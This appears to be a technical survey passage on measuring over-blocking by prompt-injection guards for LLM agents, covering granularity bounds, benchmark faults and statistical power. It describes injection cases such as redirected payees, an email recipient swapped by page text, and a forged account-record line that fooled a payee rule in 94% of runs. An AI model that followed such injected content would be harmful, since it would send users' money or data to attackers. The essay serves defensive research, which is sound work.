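Tool-Guard and Policy-Guard differ in both what they read and how they judge it, so comparing their mistakes does not show how much over-blocking comes from coarse propositions alone. The over-blocking caused by coarse propositions has a minimum that depends only on the propositions and the runs, and no rule using those propositions can go below it without missing harmful runs.

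### The least over-blocking a vocabulary allows

Suppose a guard makes one decision per run, and people have labelled every run as benign or harmful under the intended policy. Let the vocabulary $V$ be the set of atomic propositions that a rule may use, and let $V(x)$ be the list of their truth values for run $x$. Runs with the same list form a group. A rule's decision depends only on $V(x)$, so it must block or allow the whole group.

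A rule that misses no harmful run has to block every group that contains one, along with any benign runs in that group. It can allow all other groups. If $B$ is the set of benign runs and $H$ the set of harmful runs, the unavoidable over-blocking is therefore

$$m(V)=\frac{|\{b\in B:\ V(b)=V(h)\ \text{for some}\ h\in H\}|}{|B|}.$$

Adding propositions cannot raise this minimum. Let $V'$ contain all of $V$ and more. If a benign run and a harmful run have the same answers for $V'$, they also have the same answers for $V$. Every benign run that shares a group with a harmful run under $V'$ therefore already did so under $V$, and

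$$V\subseteq V'\ \Rightarrow\ m(V')\le m(V).$$

Adding a proposition can leave the minimum unchanged, for example if the proposition is "today is a weekday" and attacks happen every day. The proof covers only additions, so replacing "the payee is in the records" with "the amount is over $500" could raise the minimum.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that share a group. A user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A guard that checks only whether untrusted text influenced the call can't distinguish a run where the page supplies the summary from one where it supplies an attacker's address. Fan and colleagues prove that a guard with one trust label per tool must sometimes make a mistake in such settings, while a guard that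 checks each argument separately can avoid the mistake.

### An example with 100 benign runs

Suppose a firm's agent completes 100 benign runs. In 60 it makes no transfer, in 30 it pays a payee already in the records, in eight it pays a new payee whom the user named, and in two it pays a new payee whose details appear only in an invoice. In every attack, the agent pays a new payee whom the user did not name.

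| Propositions available | Benign runs in the same group as the attacks | Minimum over-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 100 | 100% |
| The run contains a transfer | 30 + 8 + 2 | 40% |
| Also: the payee is in the records | 8 + 2 | 10% |
| Also: the user named the payee | 2 | 2% |

Each proposition reduces over-blocking by the number of benign runs it separates from every attack. The step from 40% to 10% corresponds to the payee rule of Kekatos and colleagues, which fired on fewer benign runs in Banking but also lost some detections. Unblocking the last two benign runs would take another proposition, such as confirmation by telephone.

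The gains depend on what users ask for. If only two of a firm's 40 transfers went to known payees and 30 went to payees found in invoices, the same propositions would lower the minimum from 40% to 38% and then to 30%.

### Allowing some misses

If a rule must block every attack, rare attacks can greatly raise the minimum over-blocking rate. Suppose that five in 100 attacks pay an attacker who is in the firm's records as a known payee because he once sent it a cent. A rule that misses nothing must then also block all payments to known payees, which raises the minimum for the finest vocabulary from 2% to 32%. An owner who accepts a 5% miss rate can keep it at 2%.

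For the general case, let $b_g$ be the share of benign runs in group $g$, $h_g$ the share of harmful runs, and $\varphi_g$ the probability that the guard blocks the group. With a permitted miss rate of $\beta$, the minimum is

$$m_\beta(V)=\min_{\varphi}\sum_g b_g\varphi_g\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_g h_g(1-\varphi_g)\le\beta.$$

The best rule allows groups in order, starting with the one that has the most benign runs per harmful run, until it reaches the permitted miss rate. It may have to block a random share of the runs in the last group. In the example, if the permitted miss rate were 2.5%, the rule would block a random half of the payments to known payees, and its over-blocking rate would be 17%. An attacker could defeat such a rule by trying again, so an owner would probably block either all of these payments or none, for an over-blocking rate of 32% or 2%.

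Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, derives this trade-off from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, and shows that finer information cannot raise the minimum amount of wrongful blocking at any permitted miss rate. This is because a guard with extra propositions can still use any rule from the coarser vocabulary, with the same misses and the same wrongful blocks. Ray also shows that if every kind of benign run also occurs among the attacks, the only rule without misses is one that blocks everything.

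### Guards that decide call by call

A real guard usually decides before each call, without knowing how the run will continue. Control theorists studied this kind of problem in the 1980s, with factories and railways in mind. Ramadge and Wonham founded the theory and survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). In their model, a system produces a string of events, and a supervisor can disable only some of them. Similarly, an agent's guard can block a tool call but cannot stop an email from arriving.

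Two papers extended the theory to supervisors that see only part of what happens: *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) and *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations* by Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues (1988). Let $P(s)$ be what the supervisor sees of a string $s$, and let $K$ be the set of strings that the policy permits. The policy is observable if strings that look alike never call for different decisions. That is, for any two permitted strings $s$ and $s'$ and any event $\sigma$ that could follow both,

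$$P(s)=P(s')\ \Rightarrow\ (s\sigma\in K\iff s'\sigma\in K).$$

Ramadge and Wonham report that a supervisor can permit exactly the behaviors in $K$ if and only if $K$ is observable and enforcing it never requires stopping an event that the supervisor cannot disable. A policy of paying only known payees is not observable to a guard that cannot read the payee, so that guard must either over-block or miss attacks.

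When a policy is not observable, there may be no single best substitute. Suppose transfers are harmful only after the agent has opened a stranger's email, and the guard's log does not record which emails the agent opens. The owner could forbid transfers or remove the agent's access to email. Each choice preserves work that the other prevents, and allowing both would let the attack through. The better choice depends on whether users need transfers or email more often. The minimum $m(V)$ avoids this difficulty only because it treats each run as a single decision.

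One solution is to keep or remove all strings that look alike as a group. Ramadge and Wonham call a set of permitted strings with this property normal, and a largest normal set always exists. Using this set is equivalent to blocking every group that contains a harmful run, which can be stricter than necessary. *Supervisor Localization for Large-Scale Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2017) uses a later condition, relative observability, which also guarantees a largest solution.

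Ramadge and Wonham apply the method to two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections between stations A and B. The vehicles must never share a section, but the supervisor cannot detect every movement or stop a vehicle at every junction. It therefore holds the second vehicle at A until the first enters the fourth section, even if the first two sections are empty. This wait is over-blocking, like refusing a payment to a known supplier.

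*On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding the best supervisor is computationally intractable in general when the supervisor's observations are imperfect. For an agent with many tools, researchers may therefore have to compare the best rules they can find, which may not be the best possible.

### Why real rules block more than the minimum

The minimum assumes that the guard judges every proposition correctly. In the 100-run example, suppose the guard fails to recognize three of the 30 known payees, whom the users did not name. The finest rule then blocks five benign runs instead of two. A mistake about an attack can cause more over-blocking. If the guard wrongly judges that the user named one attacker's account, a rule that blocks every attack must also block the eight payments to payees whom users did name, and the minimum returns to 10%. The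 proof still holds, because "the guard judged that the user named the payee" is a different and less informative proposition than "the user named the payee".

Fan and colleagues measured such errors in their guard, PACT, which gives each tool argument a role, such as recipient or message body, and tracks where its value came from. On 20 real tools, the automatic version assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4%. If these errors were independent, both would be right about 67% of the time. With perfect information about origins, PACT stopped every attack in a set of diagnostic tests and let every task be completed. In full AgentDojo runs with the three strongest models, it still stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks. Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to wrong roles and origins.

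*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a monitor that first extracts facts from a dialogue and then applies rules to them. Extraction was the main source of failures, and every proposition that depended on it became less reliable as the extractor dropped more facts. The paper recommends blocking when a category is ambiguous, which prevents some missed violations but adds wrongful blocks.

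Attackers can also cause such errors on purpose. Kekatos and colleagues added one line, formatted like an account record, to 403 Banking runs that their payee rule had flagged. In 94% of them, the rule then treated the attacker's account as known. Requiring that the payee's details come in response to a lookup by the agent prevented this in every run. The same requirement had made no difference in the original replay.

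A rule can be poorly written even when its propositions are accurate. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to write permissions from the user's request before the run, and a second model can add a missing permission later. On attacked ASB tasks, agents using Llama-3.3-70B completed 40.1% of user tasks with no guard, 44.3% with the full system, and 35.8% without the later additions. Both versions of the system used the same propositions, so the 8.5-point difference between them came from legitimate steps that the first set of permissions left out.

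A rule can also be looser than its vocabulary requires. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a guard that takes earlier calls into account, reports that the guard's policies could have been tighter in the same rule language in 1.8% of AgentDojo cases and 16% of cases on Toolathlon, another agent benchmark. Some of this looseness was deliberate. The guard often leaves read-only tools unrestricted because a user's request may not specify which pages the agent will need. Restricting those tools would stop more attacks but could also break tasks that require browsing.

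Overfitting has the opposite effect on the measurement, because it makes over-blocking look lower on the test tasks than it will be in use. With enough propositions, every run has its own group and the measured minimum is zero. A rule that achieves this has memorized the runs. More generally, a group looks safe if none of the sampled attacks falls into it, and finer groups are more likely to look safe by chance. If $n$ independent attacks all fall outside a group, the largest share $p$ of future attacks that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

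$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

AgentDojo now has 35 attacker goals. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, a group containing none of them could receive about 8% of future attacks.

### A test that changes only the propositions

To measure the effect of granularity, researchers would start with nested vocabularies, each containing all the propositions of the previous one. At each level, they would use the same amount of effort to search for the best rule on one set of tasks, then measure that rule on another set. They should assign each task and each attacker goal entirely to one set, since repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

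To compare coarser and finer rules fairly, researchers must keep the agent, its prompt and its treatment after a block the same. A finer rule can produce a more helpful explanation, which can change whether the agent finishes its task. *APEX* (2026), which presents another guard, shows how much the treatment after a block can matter. On one set of ASB attacks, the guard blocked the injected call in all 2,040 cases, and a single round of replanning returned the agent to the user's task in all but 11. Researchers could use the same refusal message at every level and test better explanations separately.

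The agents also have to run live, because recorded runs do not determine what happens after a block. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems, A and B, that each propose two calls. The guard cannot tell harmful calls from harmless ones. The first call is harmful with probability $q$, and if the guard allows it, the second is always harmless. The two systems therefore look identical in recordings made without blocking. If the guard blocks the first call, A's second call is still harmless, but B's is harmful with probability $p$. A guard that must miss nothing blocks the first call in both systems and also has to block the second in B. The expected number of harmless calls blocked is

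$$F_A=1-q,\qquad F_B=(1-q)+(1-p).$$

With $p=q=\tfrac12$, the guard blocks twice as many harmless calls in B as in A.

Ray also reran a small agent on AgentDojo with and without guards. In 389 paired attacked cases, the stricter guard prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the guard in place. A replay could not have revealed those five. Some of these changes may be due to chance, so each condition should include several runs per task.

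Researchers should also trace each failure to its cause. Across 5,486 attacked cases, *APEX* counted 813 in which the agent did not complete the user's task. In 597 of these, the guard had blocked nothing that the task required, so counting all 813 as over-blocking would have overstated it nearly fourfold.

Finally, the comparison must hold attack success equal, or a rule could look more precise simply because it lets more attacks through. At each level of granularity, researchers could tune several rules, from lenient to strict, and report the utility cost at fixed attack success rates such as 1% and 5%. If the agent resists the attacks, they can feed the attacker's calls directly to the guard. The main result would be a curve of utility cost against granularity for each attack success rate. A second curve, showing the minimum share of benign runs that any rule must block, would help separate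 over-blocking caused by the limited vocabulary from over-blocking caused by poor rules. Because agents can recover from blocks, researchers would also need to report how many benign runs each rule blocked.

The test needs many different tasks. If a new proposition turns eight failures in 100 tasks into successes and causes no new failures, the exact McNemar test gives $p=2\times(\tfrac12)^8\approx0.008$. On AgentDojo's 16 Banking tasks, the same rate of improvement would change about one task, which is too few to detect.

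### How close published studies come

No published study appears to have done all of this. Kekatos and colleagues used nested levels of information but only replayed recordings. Kolluri and colleagues used a series of labels, but most steps in the series also changed the agent. *ToolGuardian* (2026) varied how thoroughly it described 16 tools, but ran its 20 tests of live authorization only with the most detailed descriptions.

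Li and colleagues tested four permission scopes, each of which adds a condition to the previous one. They used 551 proposed calls, some recorded and some constructed, and labelled 285 of them unauthorized and 227 legitimate.

| What a permission specifies | Unauthorized calls allowed, Banking | Unauthorized calls allowed, ASB | Legitimate calls allowed | Benign tasks completed, Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
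| Tool | 89.29% | 89.05% | 100% | 41.67% |
| Also the source of the arguments | 84.52% | 79.60% | 100% | 40.62% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% | 100% | 41.67% |
| Also the number of uses | 5.95% | 0.00% | 100% | 39.58% |

Here the coarse rule allows too much, and each added condition narrows it. The finer scopes stopped far more unauthorized calls without rejecting any legitimate ones. The small drop in completed tasks, from 41.67% to 39.58%, matches 40 and 38 successes in 96 runs and could easily be chance. But the sizes of the security gains depend partly on the test set, to which the researchers deliberately added violations of the last two conditions.

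The table does not compare utility at equal security, but a rough estimate is possible. To allow only 5.95% of unauthorized calls in Banking, a guard that checks only the tool would have to reject about 93% of the calls it now allows. If every tool had the same mix of legitimate and unauthorized calls, the guard would allow only about 7% of the legitimate ones.

*Sapien* compared lists of permitted tools with finer rules on the same tasks. The finer rules blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of AgentDojo's 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 82.7% to 86.8% for the lists. On Toolathlon, agents also completed more tasks with the finer rules. This is good evidence that detail can improve both security and utility, but the comparison covers only two levels of detail and does not hold attack success constant. The security figures also come from an analysis of which calls each policy would permit,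 not from live attacks. Fan and colleagues compared utility at equal security and found that PACT's task completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than CaMeL's. However, CaMeL is a different system, not a coarser version of PACT.

*PL-Guard* (2026) varied only the level of policy detail, but it tested chat prompts instead of tool calls. Moving from a minimal to a detailed policy reduced wrongful refusals from 16.4% to 14.4% and unsafe answers from 2.0% to 0.5%. A very detailed policy reduced neither any further and took slightly longer to run. The test set, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts, so the reduction in wrongful refusals amounts to five prompts, which is too few to show where added detail stops helping.

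### Whether to start with coarse rules

Without such measurements, the owner of a new agent has to choose how coarse the first rules should be. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) argue for starting with strict rules and refining them later. A wrongful block disrupts the user but is "monitorable and amendable", whereas the harm from an unsafe sequence of calls may be irreversible.

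Coarse rules also produce records that help refine them. In the 100-run example, a "no transfers" rule would log 40 blocked payments. A reviewer would find that 30 of them were to known payees and could start by adding a proposition for whether the payee is known. A loose rule leaves no comparable list of missed attacks, because a theft can look like an ordinary payment.

A coarse rule can be better than a finer one even when it blocks many more benign runs. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs are attacks, and that a finer rule misses five of the 100 attacks while a ban on transfers misses none. If the finer rule blocks 2% of benign runs and the ban blocks 40%, the ban causes 3,762 more wrongful blocks. The ban is still better if one missed attack does more harm than about 750 wrongful blocks. That is plausible for large payments, if a wrongful block delays a user by only a minute or two, but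 not for most messages or calendar changes.

Schneider and colleagues built a guard that combines the policies of all the tools an agent requests and enforces the strictest. By default, it rejects 79.2% of pairs of the 16 policies in the test catalog and 95.5% of triples. In a more lenient mode, it rejects 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These are not over-blocking rates, because users may never need most of these combinations. But in both modes, the email policy is incompatible with every other policy, so an agent could not read an internal wiki page and email a summary of it.

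Correcting a wrongful block may also be harder than the argument implies. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their guard cannot distinguish correct blocks from wrongful ones. It reports which policy caused the refusal, but a person has to judge whether the policy is too coarse, and only the policy's owner can relax it. Meanwhile, users face repeated failures, and some may stop asking the agent for that kind of work, so those requests will be missing from the log. Some wrongful blocks also do lasting harm, such as when a blocked tax payment misses its deadline.

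Asking for approval instead of blocking risks confirmation fatigue. Users who can switch the guard off may also do that, and then it stops no attacks at all. Suppose that a share $u$ of users switch it off, that the guard misses a share $\beta$ of attacks when it is on, and that every attack on an unguarded agent succeeds. If attackers target all users equally, the overall miss rate is

$$u+(1-u)\beta.$$

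If a coarse guard caught every attack but 6% of users switched it off, 6% of attacks would get through. A finer guard that missed 5% of attacks would be safer if everyone left it on. An owner who starts with coarse rules therefore needs to track how many users disable the guard as well as what it blocks. Limiting the coarse rules to irreversible actions, such as large payments, would give users fewer reasons to disable the guard.

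## Comparing rule sets across benchmarks

Published results for two rule sets often come from different benchmarks and models, so the difference between their utility costs reflects the tasks, the agent and the scoring as well as the rules. Even the same defense on the same benchmark can produce very different figures. On AgentDojo, the tool filter raised benign utility slightly in the 2024 tests but lowered it by 13.4 points in Shi and colleagues' tests. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of 51.5 points, from 86.0% to 34.5%, with GPT-4.1.

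### Faults in AgentDojo and ASB

Some differences come from faults in the benchmarks. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the 2025 study that found the overwritten bill in AgentDojo, also found overly rigid scoring code. In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice. The code checks that Alice's inbox contains exactly one more message than before, so an agent fails if it sends her the right summary and one other message.

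The researchers corrected both faults. In their revised version, the attacker's text appears below the bill instead of replacing it, and the utility functions check for the right content instead of counting messages. The table shows GPT-4o's average results on both versions across the four environments, in percent.

| Measure | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility, no defense | 83.0 | 82.0 |
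| Utility under attack, no defense | 60.9 | 72.2 |
| Utility under attack, with the Sanitizer | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| Attack success, no defense | 34.2 | 34.3 |

Utility under attack rose by 11.3 percentage points, which the study describes in relative terms as an improvement of more than 18%. Benign utility hardly changed, so these faults barely affect the best measure of over-blocking, but they can distort comparisons made under attack. The Sanitizer, a defense from the same study, uses a language model to remove injected instructions from tool results. It seemed to raise utility under attack by 7.1 points on the original version, but by only 0.4 points on the revised one.

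The new scoring also changes what utility under attack means. Debenedetti and colleagues count an attacked case as solved only if there are no harmful side effects, and an extra message sent for the attacker could be one. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable for this metric, even for the same agent.

*What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) found another fault in the Slack environment. One of the places where AgentDojo inserts the attacker's text is also a channel's identifier, so the attack changes which channel later calls refer to. The study also found that the injected text reached the agent in only 1,089 of 2,592 attacked runs (42%), so an attack success rate over all runs depends partly on how often the agent opens the affected data.

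The faults in ASB are more serious. For each step of a task, the agent selects some tools, and the benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to the selection. Any call to that tool counts as a successful attack. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, attack success without a defense fell to 9.25%. They compare this with 73.6% on the original version, but in their full results that figure is for an agent using delimiters as a defense, and the undefended rate is 67.5%. For Llama-3.3-70B, attack success fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%, so the forced tool accounts for most of the original attack success for GPT-4o but not for Llama.

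The revision does not fix how ASB measures completed tasks. Its tools take no arguments and return fixed text, and a task counts as complete if the agent called the right tools, in any order. Llama-3.3-70B scored 100% by calling every available tool at every step. Because the tool calls contain no payees or amounts, a rule that checks them can have a low utility cost on ASB, but this is no evidence that the rule is precise. The researchers advise against using ASB's numbers in future evaluations.

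The main results table in *Indirect Prompt Injections* also shows how a mismatched baseline can mislead. It lists GPT-4o's benign utility as 83.0% without a defense, from the researchers' own runs, and 73.1% with the tool filter, which matches the 2024 paper's figure. Comparing the two suggests that the filter lowered benign utility by 9.9 points. But in the 2024 runs the baseline was 69.0%, so the filter raised it by 4.1 points.

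### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

Some studies also count over-blocking by call or tool result, while others count it by task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports over-blocking by tool result and by task for 15 injection detectors. Liu ran the reference solution of every AgentDojo task without a language model or an attack. This produced 339 harmless tool results from 97 tasks, so every flag was a false alarm. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the results, but 69.1% of the tasks contained at least one flagged result and would be stopped if a single flag ended the run.

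A task gives a detector several chances to make a mistake. If it flags each harmless result with probability $q$, and a task produces $m$ results, the probability of at least one flag is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

The formula assumes that the flags are independent and that every result is equally likely to cause one. AgentDojo's tasks produce about 3.5 results on average (339/97), and τ-bench's produce about 2.3 (1,533/675). The table compares the formula's predictions with Liu's counts, in percent.

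| Detector | Benchmark | Harmless results flagged | Tasks stopped, by the formula | Tasks stopped, as counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | AgentDojo | 30.1 | 71 | 69.1 |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 29.5 | 71 | 59.8 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | AgentDojo | 31.9 | 74 | 53.6 |
| ProtectAI v2 | τ-bench | 66.9 | 92 | 80.3 |
| PIGuard | τ-bench | 11.0 | 23 | 20.9 |

The formula is nearly right for ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo but 20 points too high for Prompt Guard 1. Prompt Guard 1 flagged more results than ProtectAI v2 but would stop fewer tasks, because its false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks. Using an average for $m$ also makes the prediction too high, since a second or third flag in a long task has no further effect. Researchers who have the records should therefore count tasks directly and use the formula only when a study reports just a per-call rate.

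If a guard that checks each call wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate calls, it will block at least one call in about 10% of tasks with five calls and 33% of tasks with 20. A benchmark with longer tasks can therefore make the same guard look much stricter, although these blocking rates do not measure utility cost.

### Whether rankings carry over

Liu repeated the test on τ-bench, which has different authors, tools and data formats. Detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to have many on τ-bench too. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.67 (p = 0.001), so about five in six pairs of detectors came in the same order on both benchmarks. A detector's false-alarm rate could still change greatly. Prismor, for example, flagged 6.5% of harmless results on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench. Rankings by the share of attacks detected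 were only weakly correlated between the benchmarks (0.28, p = 0.17).

The 0.67 is for detectors and may not apply to rule sets. A detector reads text and can run on a new benchmark unchanged, but a rule such as "pay only known payees" refers to particular tools and records, so someone has to rewrite it for each benchmark, and the new version may be better or worse. Tool names may also affect utility. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports suggestive evidence that adding threatening words to the names of harmless AgentDojo tools shifts benign utility.

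Du and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they ran the same 13 defenses on four benchmarks. They also built their own guard, RATION, which enforces limits stated in the user's request and caps the number of calls based on earlier runs of similar tasks. The table shows benign utility (%) for RATION and the four defenses closest to rule sets, with attack success (%) in brackets.

| Defense | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap | ASB |
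|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 (62.5) | 68.3 (53.7) | 80.7 (38.7) | 77.8 (46.8) |
| Progent | 80.9 (7.1) | 6.7 (2.2) | 77.1 (31.1) | 81.0 (0.7) |
| DRIFT | 73.1 (9.2) | 36.7 (5.4) | 67.5 (29.2) | 78.0 (9.5) |
| CaMeL | 42.5 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.2) | 68.7 (28.4) | 44.8 (19.0) |
| Tool filter | 34.5 (3.4) | 0.0 (0.0) | 29.0 (11.2) | 56.8 (9.5) |
| RATION | 83.6 (0.0) | 63.3 (1.4) | 80.4 (16.5) | 80.0 (0.0) |

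Progent lowered utility by 5.1 points on AgentDojo and 61.7 on AgentDyn. DRIFT did worse than Progent on AgentDojo but much better on AgentDyn. Part of this reversal may come from the software, because Du and colleagues used released code where they could, and Progent's released adapter for AgentDyn turns off policy updates by default. RATION's results may overstate its performance, because its limits came from undefended runs of other tasks on the same benchmark, an advantage none of the other defenses had.

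The figures in brackets matter as much as the others. On DTap, Progent lowered utility by only 3.6 points, but about 80% as many attacks succeeded as without a defense. The tool filter stopped far more attacks but lowered utility by 51.7 points. These results do not show which defense has the more precise rules, since a stricter version of Progent might lose just as many tasks. *CT0* reports that a guard based on fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but that the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks with the guard, compared with 42 without it.

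Baselines also differ between research teams. *Kairos* reports an attack success rate of 47.0% on AgentDojo for GPT-4.1 with no defense, while Du and colleagues report 62.5%. Anyone testing a new guard therefore needs to measure a new baseline in the same set-up, even if someone has already published one for the same model and benchmark.

### Restrictions that count as permission

Studies can also falsely appear to agree because of how they score partial restrictions. *ToolGuardian* vets tools before an agent may use them. It can admit a tool outright, with a warning or with restrictions, or reject it. The researchers tested it on eight benign tools and eight malicious copies, with four amounts of evidence. For the main scores, they counted every decision except rejection as permission. These are the results for the version that uses logical rules.

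| Evidence about each tool | Benign tools fully admitted | Benign tools restricted | Benign tools rejected | Malicious tools rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0 of 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 of 8 |
| Also its system calls | 0 of 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 of 8 |
| Also its effects in a trial run | 0 of 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 of 8 |
| Also its source code | 0 of 8 | 6 | 2 | 7 of 8 |

Yes-or-no scoring can hide the utility cost of restrictions. With system calls or trial runs as evidence, ToolGuardian restricted all eight benign tools, but the scoring shows no wrongful rejections. The study notes that restrictions cause friction but does not measure how many tasks an agent would fail because of them. The scoring can also understate protection, because a restricted malicious tool counts as a miss even if the restriction would prevent the harm.

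A guard that asks a person for approval raises the same problem. One study may count the request as a block and another as permission, so identical behavior can look like a large difference in utility. Reporting each outcome separately avoids this, as does running tasks with the restrictions in force. The sample here is also small, so even zero rejections among eight benign tools is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 31%.

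### Adjusting for the mix of tasks

Many rules affect only tasks in which the agent changes something (write tasks), so a rule set appears to reduce utility less on a benchmark with a smaller share of them. Suppose that rule set A makes the agent fail 30% of write tasks, rule set B makes it fail 10%, and neither affects read tasks. If A is tested on a benchmark with 20% write tasks, it lowers utility by 6 points. If B is tested on a benchmark with 80% write tasks, it lowers utility by 8 points. A seems better, although it makes the agent fail write tasks three times as often.

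To compare them fairly, one can calculate both costs for the same mix. Let $L_W$ and $L_R$ be the losses on write and read tasks in percentage points, and let $w$ be the share of write tasks in the chosen mix. Then

$$\text{adjusted utility cost}=w\,L_W+(1-w)\,L_R.$$

| Share of write tasks | Cost of A (points) | Cost of B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | 15 | 5 |
| 80% | 24 | 8 |

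The best choice of $w$ is the share of write tasks in the owner's records. With more task types, the formula has one term for each. An unadjusted average would be almost meaningless for an agent that works in only one domain if domains differ as much as they do in DTap, where LeanGuard reduced utility by anywhere from 0 to 86.7 points.

The averaging method can change the result even within one benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* tested AgentDojo's injection detector on GPT-4o and found that it lowered benign utility by 68 points in Slack but only 20 in Workspace. Across the whole benchmark, the average drop is 42.5 points if each environment has equal weight, but 37.8 points if each task does, because Workspace contains 40 of the 97 tasks.

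An adjusted figure is only as reliable as the smallest group behind it. If each benchmark in the example had 100 tasks, A's 30% would come from six failures in 20 write tasks, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 54%. B's 10% would come from eight failures in 80, with an interval of about 4% to 19%. At an equal mix, A could lower the score by 6 to 27 points and B by 2 to 9, so A probably lowers it more, but this is not certain.

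The adjustment also assumes that write tasks are similar across the two benchmarks. If all payments go to known payees on one benchmark and to new payees on the other, researchers need to separate these groups too. Reweighting cannot estimate the loss on a type of task that a benchmark lacks.

### Percentage points and the share retained

The injection detector also shows why a loss in percentage points can mislead. On AgentDojo, it lowered benign utility from 83.0% to 40.5%, a loss of 42.5 points. On τ-bench, utility fell from 51.7% to 6.9%, a loss of 44.8 points. The losses are similar, but the agent kept about half of its successes on AgentDojo and only 13% on τ-bench. This second measure is

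$$\text{share retained}=\frac{\text{benign utility with the guard}}{\text{benign utility without it}}.$$

The loss in points is more useful to an owner who wants to know how many of the next 100 requests will fail because of the guard. The share of utility retained is better for comparing agents of different ability, because a weak agent has few successes to lose. Both figures should be reported with the baseline. A drop in utility from 4% to 2% is a loss of only two points but half the agent's successes, and on 100 tasks it amounts to two tasks.

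Both measures are also net figures. Researchers with per-task results can instead report the fraction of originally successful tasks that still succeed.

When the baseline is close to zero, neither measure works well. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, therefore used the share of harmless tasks that a defense wrongly refuses. This separates the defense's behavior from the agent's lack of skill, but it does not measure how much useful work the agent would have completed.

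### The smallest loss that 97 tasks can reveal

AgentDojo has 97 tasks. If an agent attempts each task once with a guard and once without it, and the guard breaks some tasks but helps with none, the loss is significant under an exact McNemar test only when at least six tasks break, a drop of 6.2 percentage points. The true loss must be about 8 points for an 80% chance of observing six or more broken tasks.

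That calculation is optimistic because it ignores chance differences between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely output, did not remove the variation. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points on 500 tasks, it would be about 3.4 points on 97 similar tasks. The difference between two runs on those 97 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points.

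Repeated runs reduce this noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test will probably detect. For the same agent with and without a guard, it becomes

$$\delta=2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+2\sigma^2/K}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $K$ is the number of runs per task in each condition, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs of the same task, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the guard's true effect across tasks. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues imply a $\sigma^2$ of about 0.11. If the guard makes a fraction $\delta$ of the tasks impossible and does not affect the rest, $\omega^2$ is about $\delta(1-\delta)$. With 97 tasks, these values give the following rough limits.

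| Runs of each task in each condition | Smallest loss likely to be detected (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 9 |
| Unlimited | 7–8 |

An agent that completes nearly every task varies less from run to run than these coding agents did, so its detection limits with few runs would be lower. But even with unlimited runs, the limit is still 7 to 8 points, because repeating the same tasks doesn't measure how the guard would affect other tasks. Detecting a loss of 3 points, about what Progent lost in Shi and colleagues' tests, would take roughly 250 tasks with unlimited runs or 650 tasks with five runs each.

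Attacked cases don't solve this problem either. AgentDojo's 949 cases reuse the same 97 user tasks, so if a guard blocks a payment that one task needs, it may spoil every attacked version of that task. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related results as a group. Let $d_{t,i}$ be the change in outcome for case $i$ of task $t$, $\bar d$ the average change, and $n$ here the number of cases. The clustered standard error is

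$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_t\Bigl(\sum_i (d_{t,i}-\bar d)\Bigr)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within each task before the total is squared, so nine identical failures of one task do not count as nine independent failures. On real question sets, Miller found clustered standard errors up to three times as large as ordinary ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this correction.

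For the undefended agent on AgentDojo, *RATION* reports a margin of error of 6.8 points for benign utility and 3.6 points for utility under attack. Both depend on the same 97 user tasks, so the smaller margin was probably calculated as if the attacked cases were independent, which would make it too narrow.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no cost"

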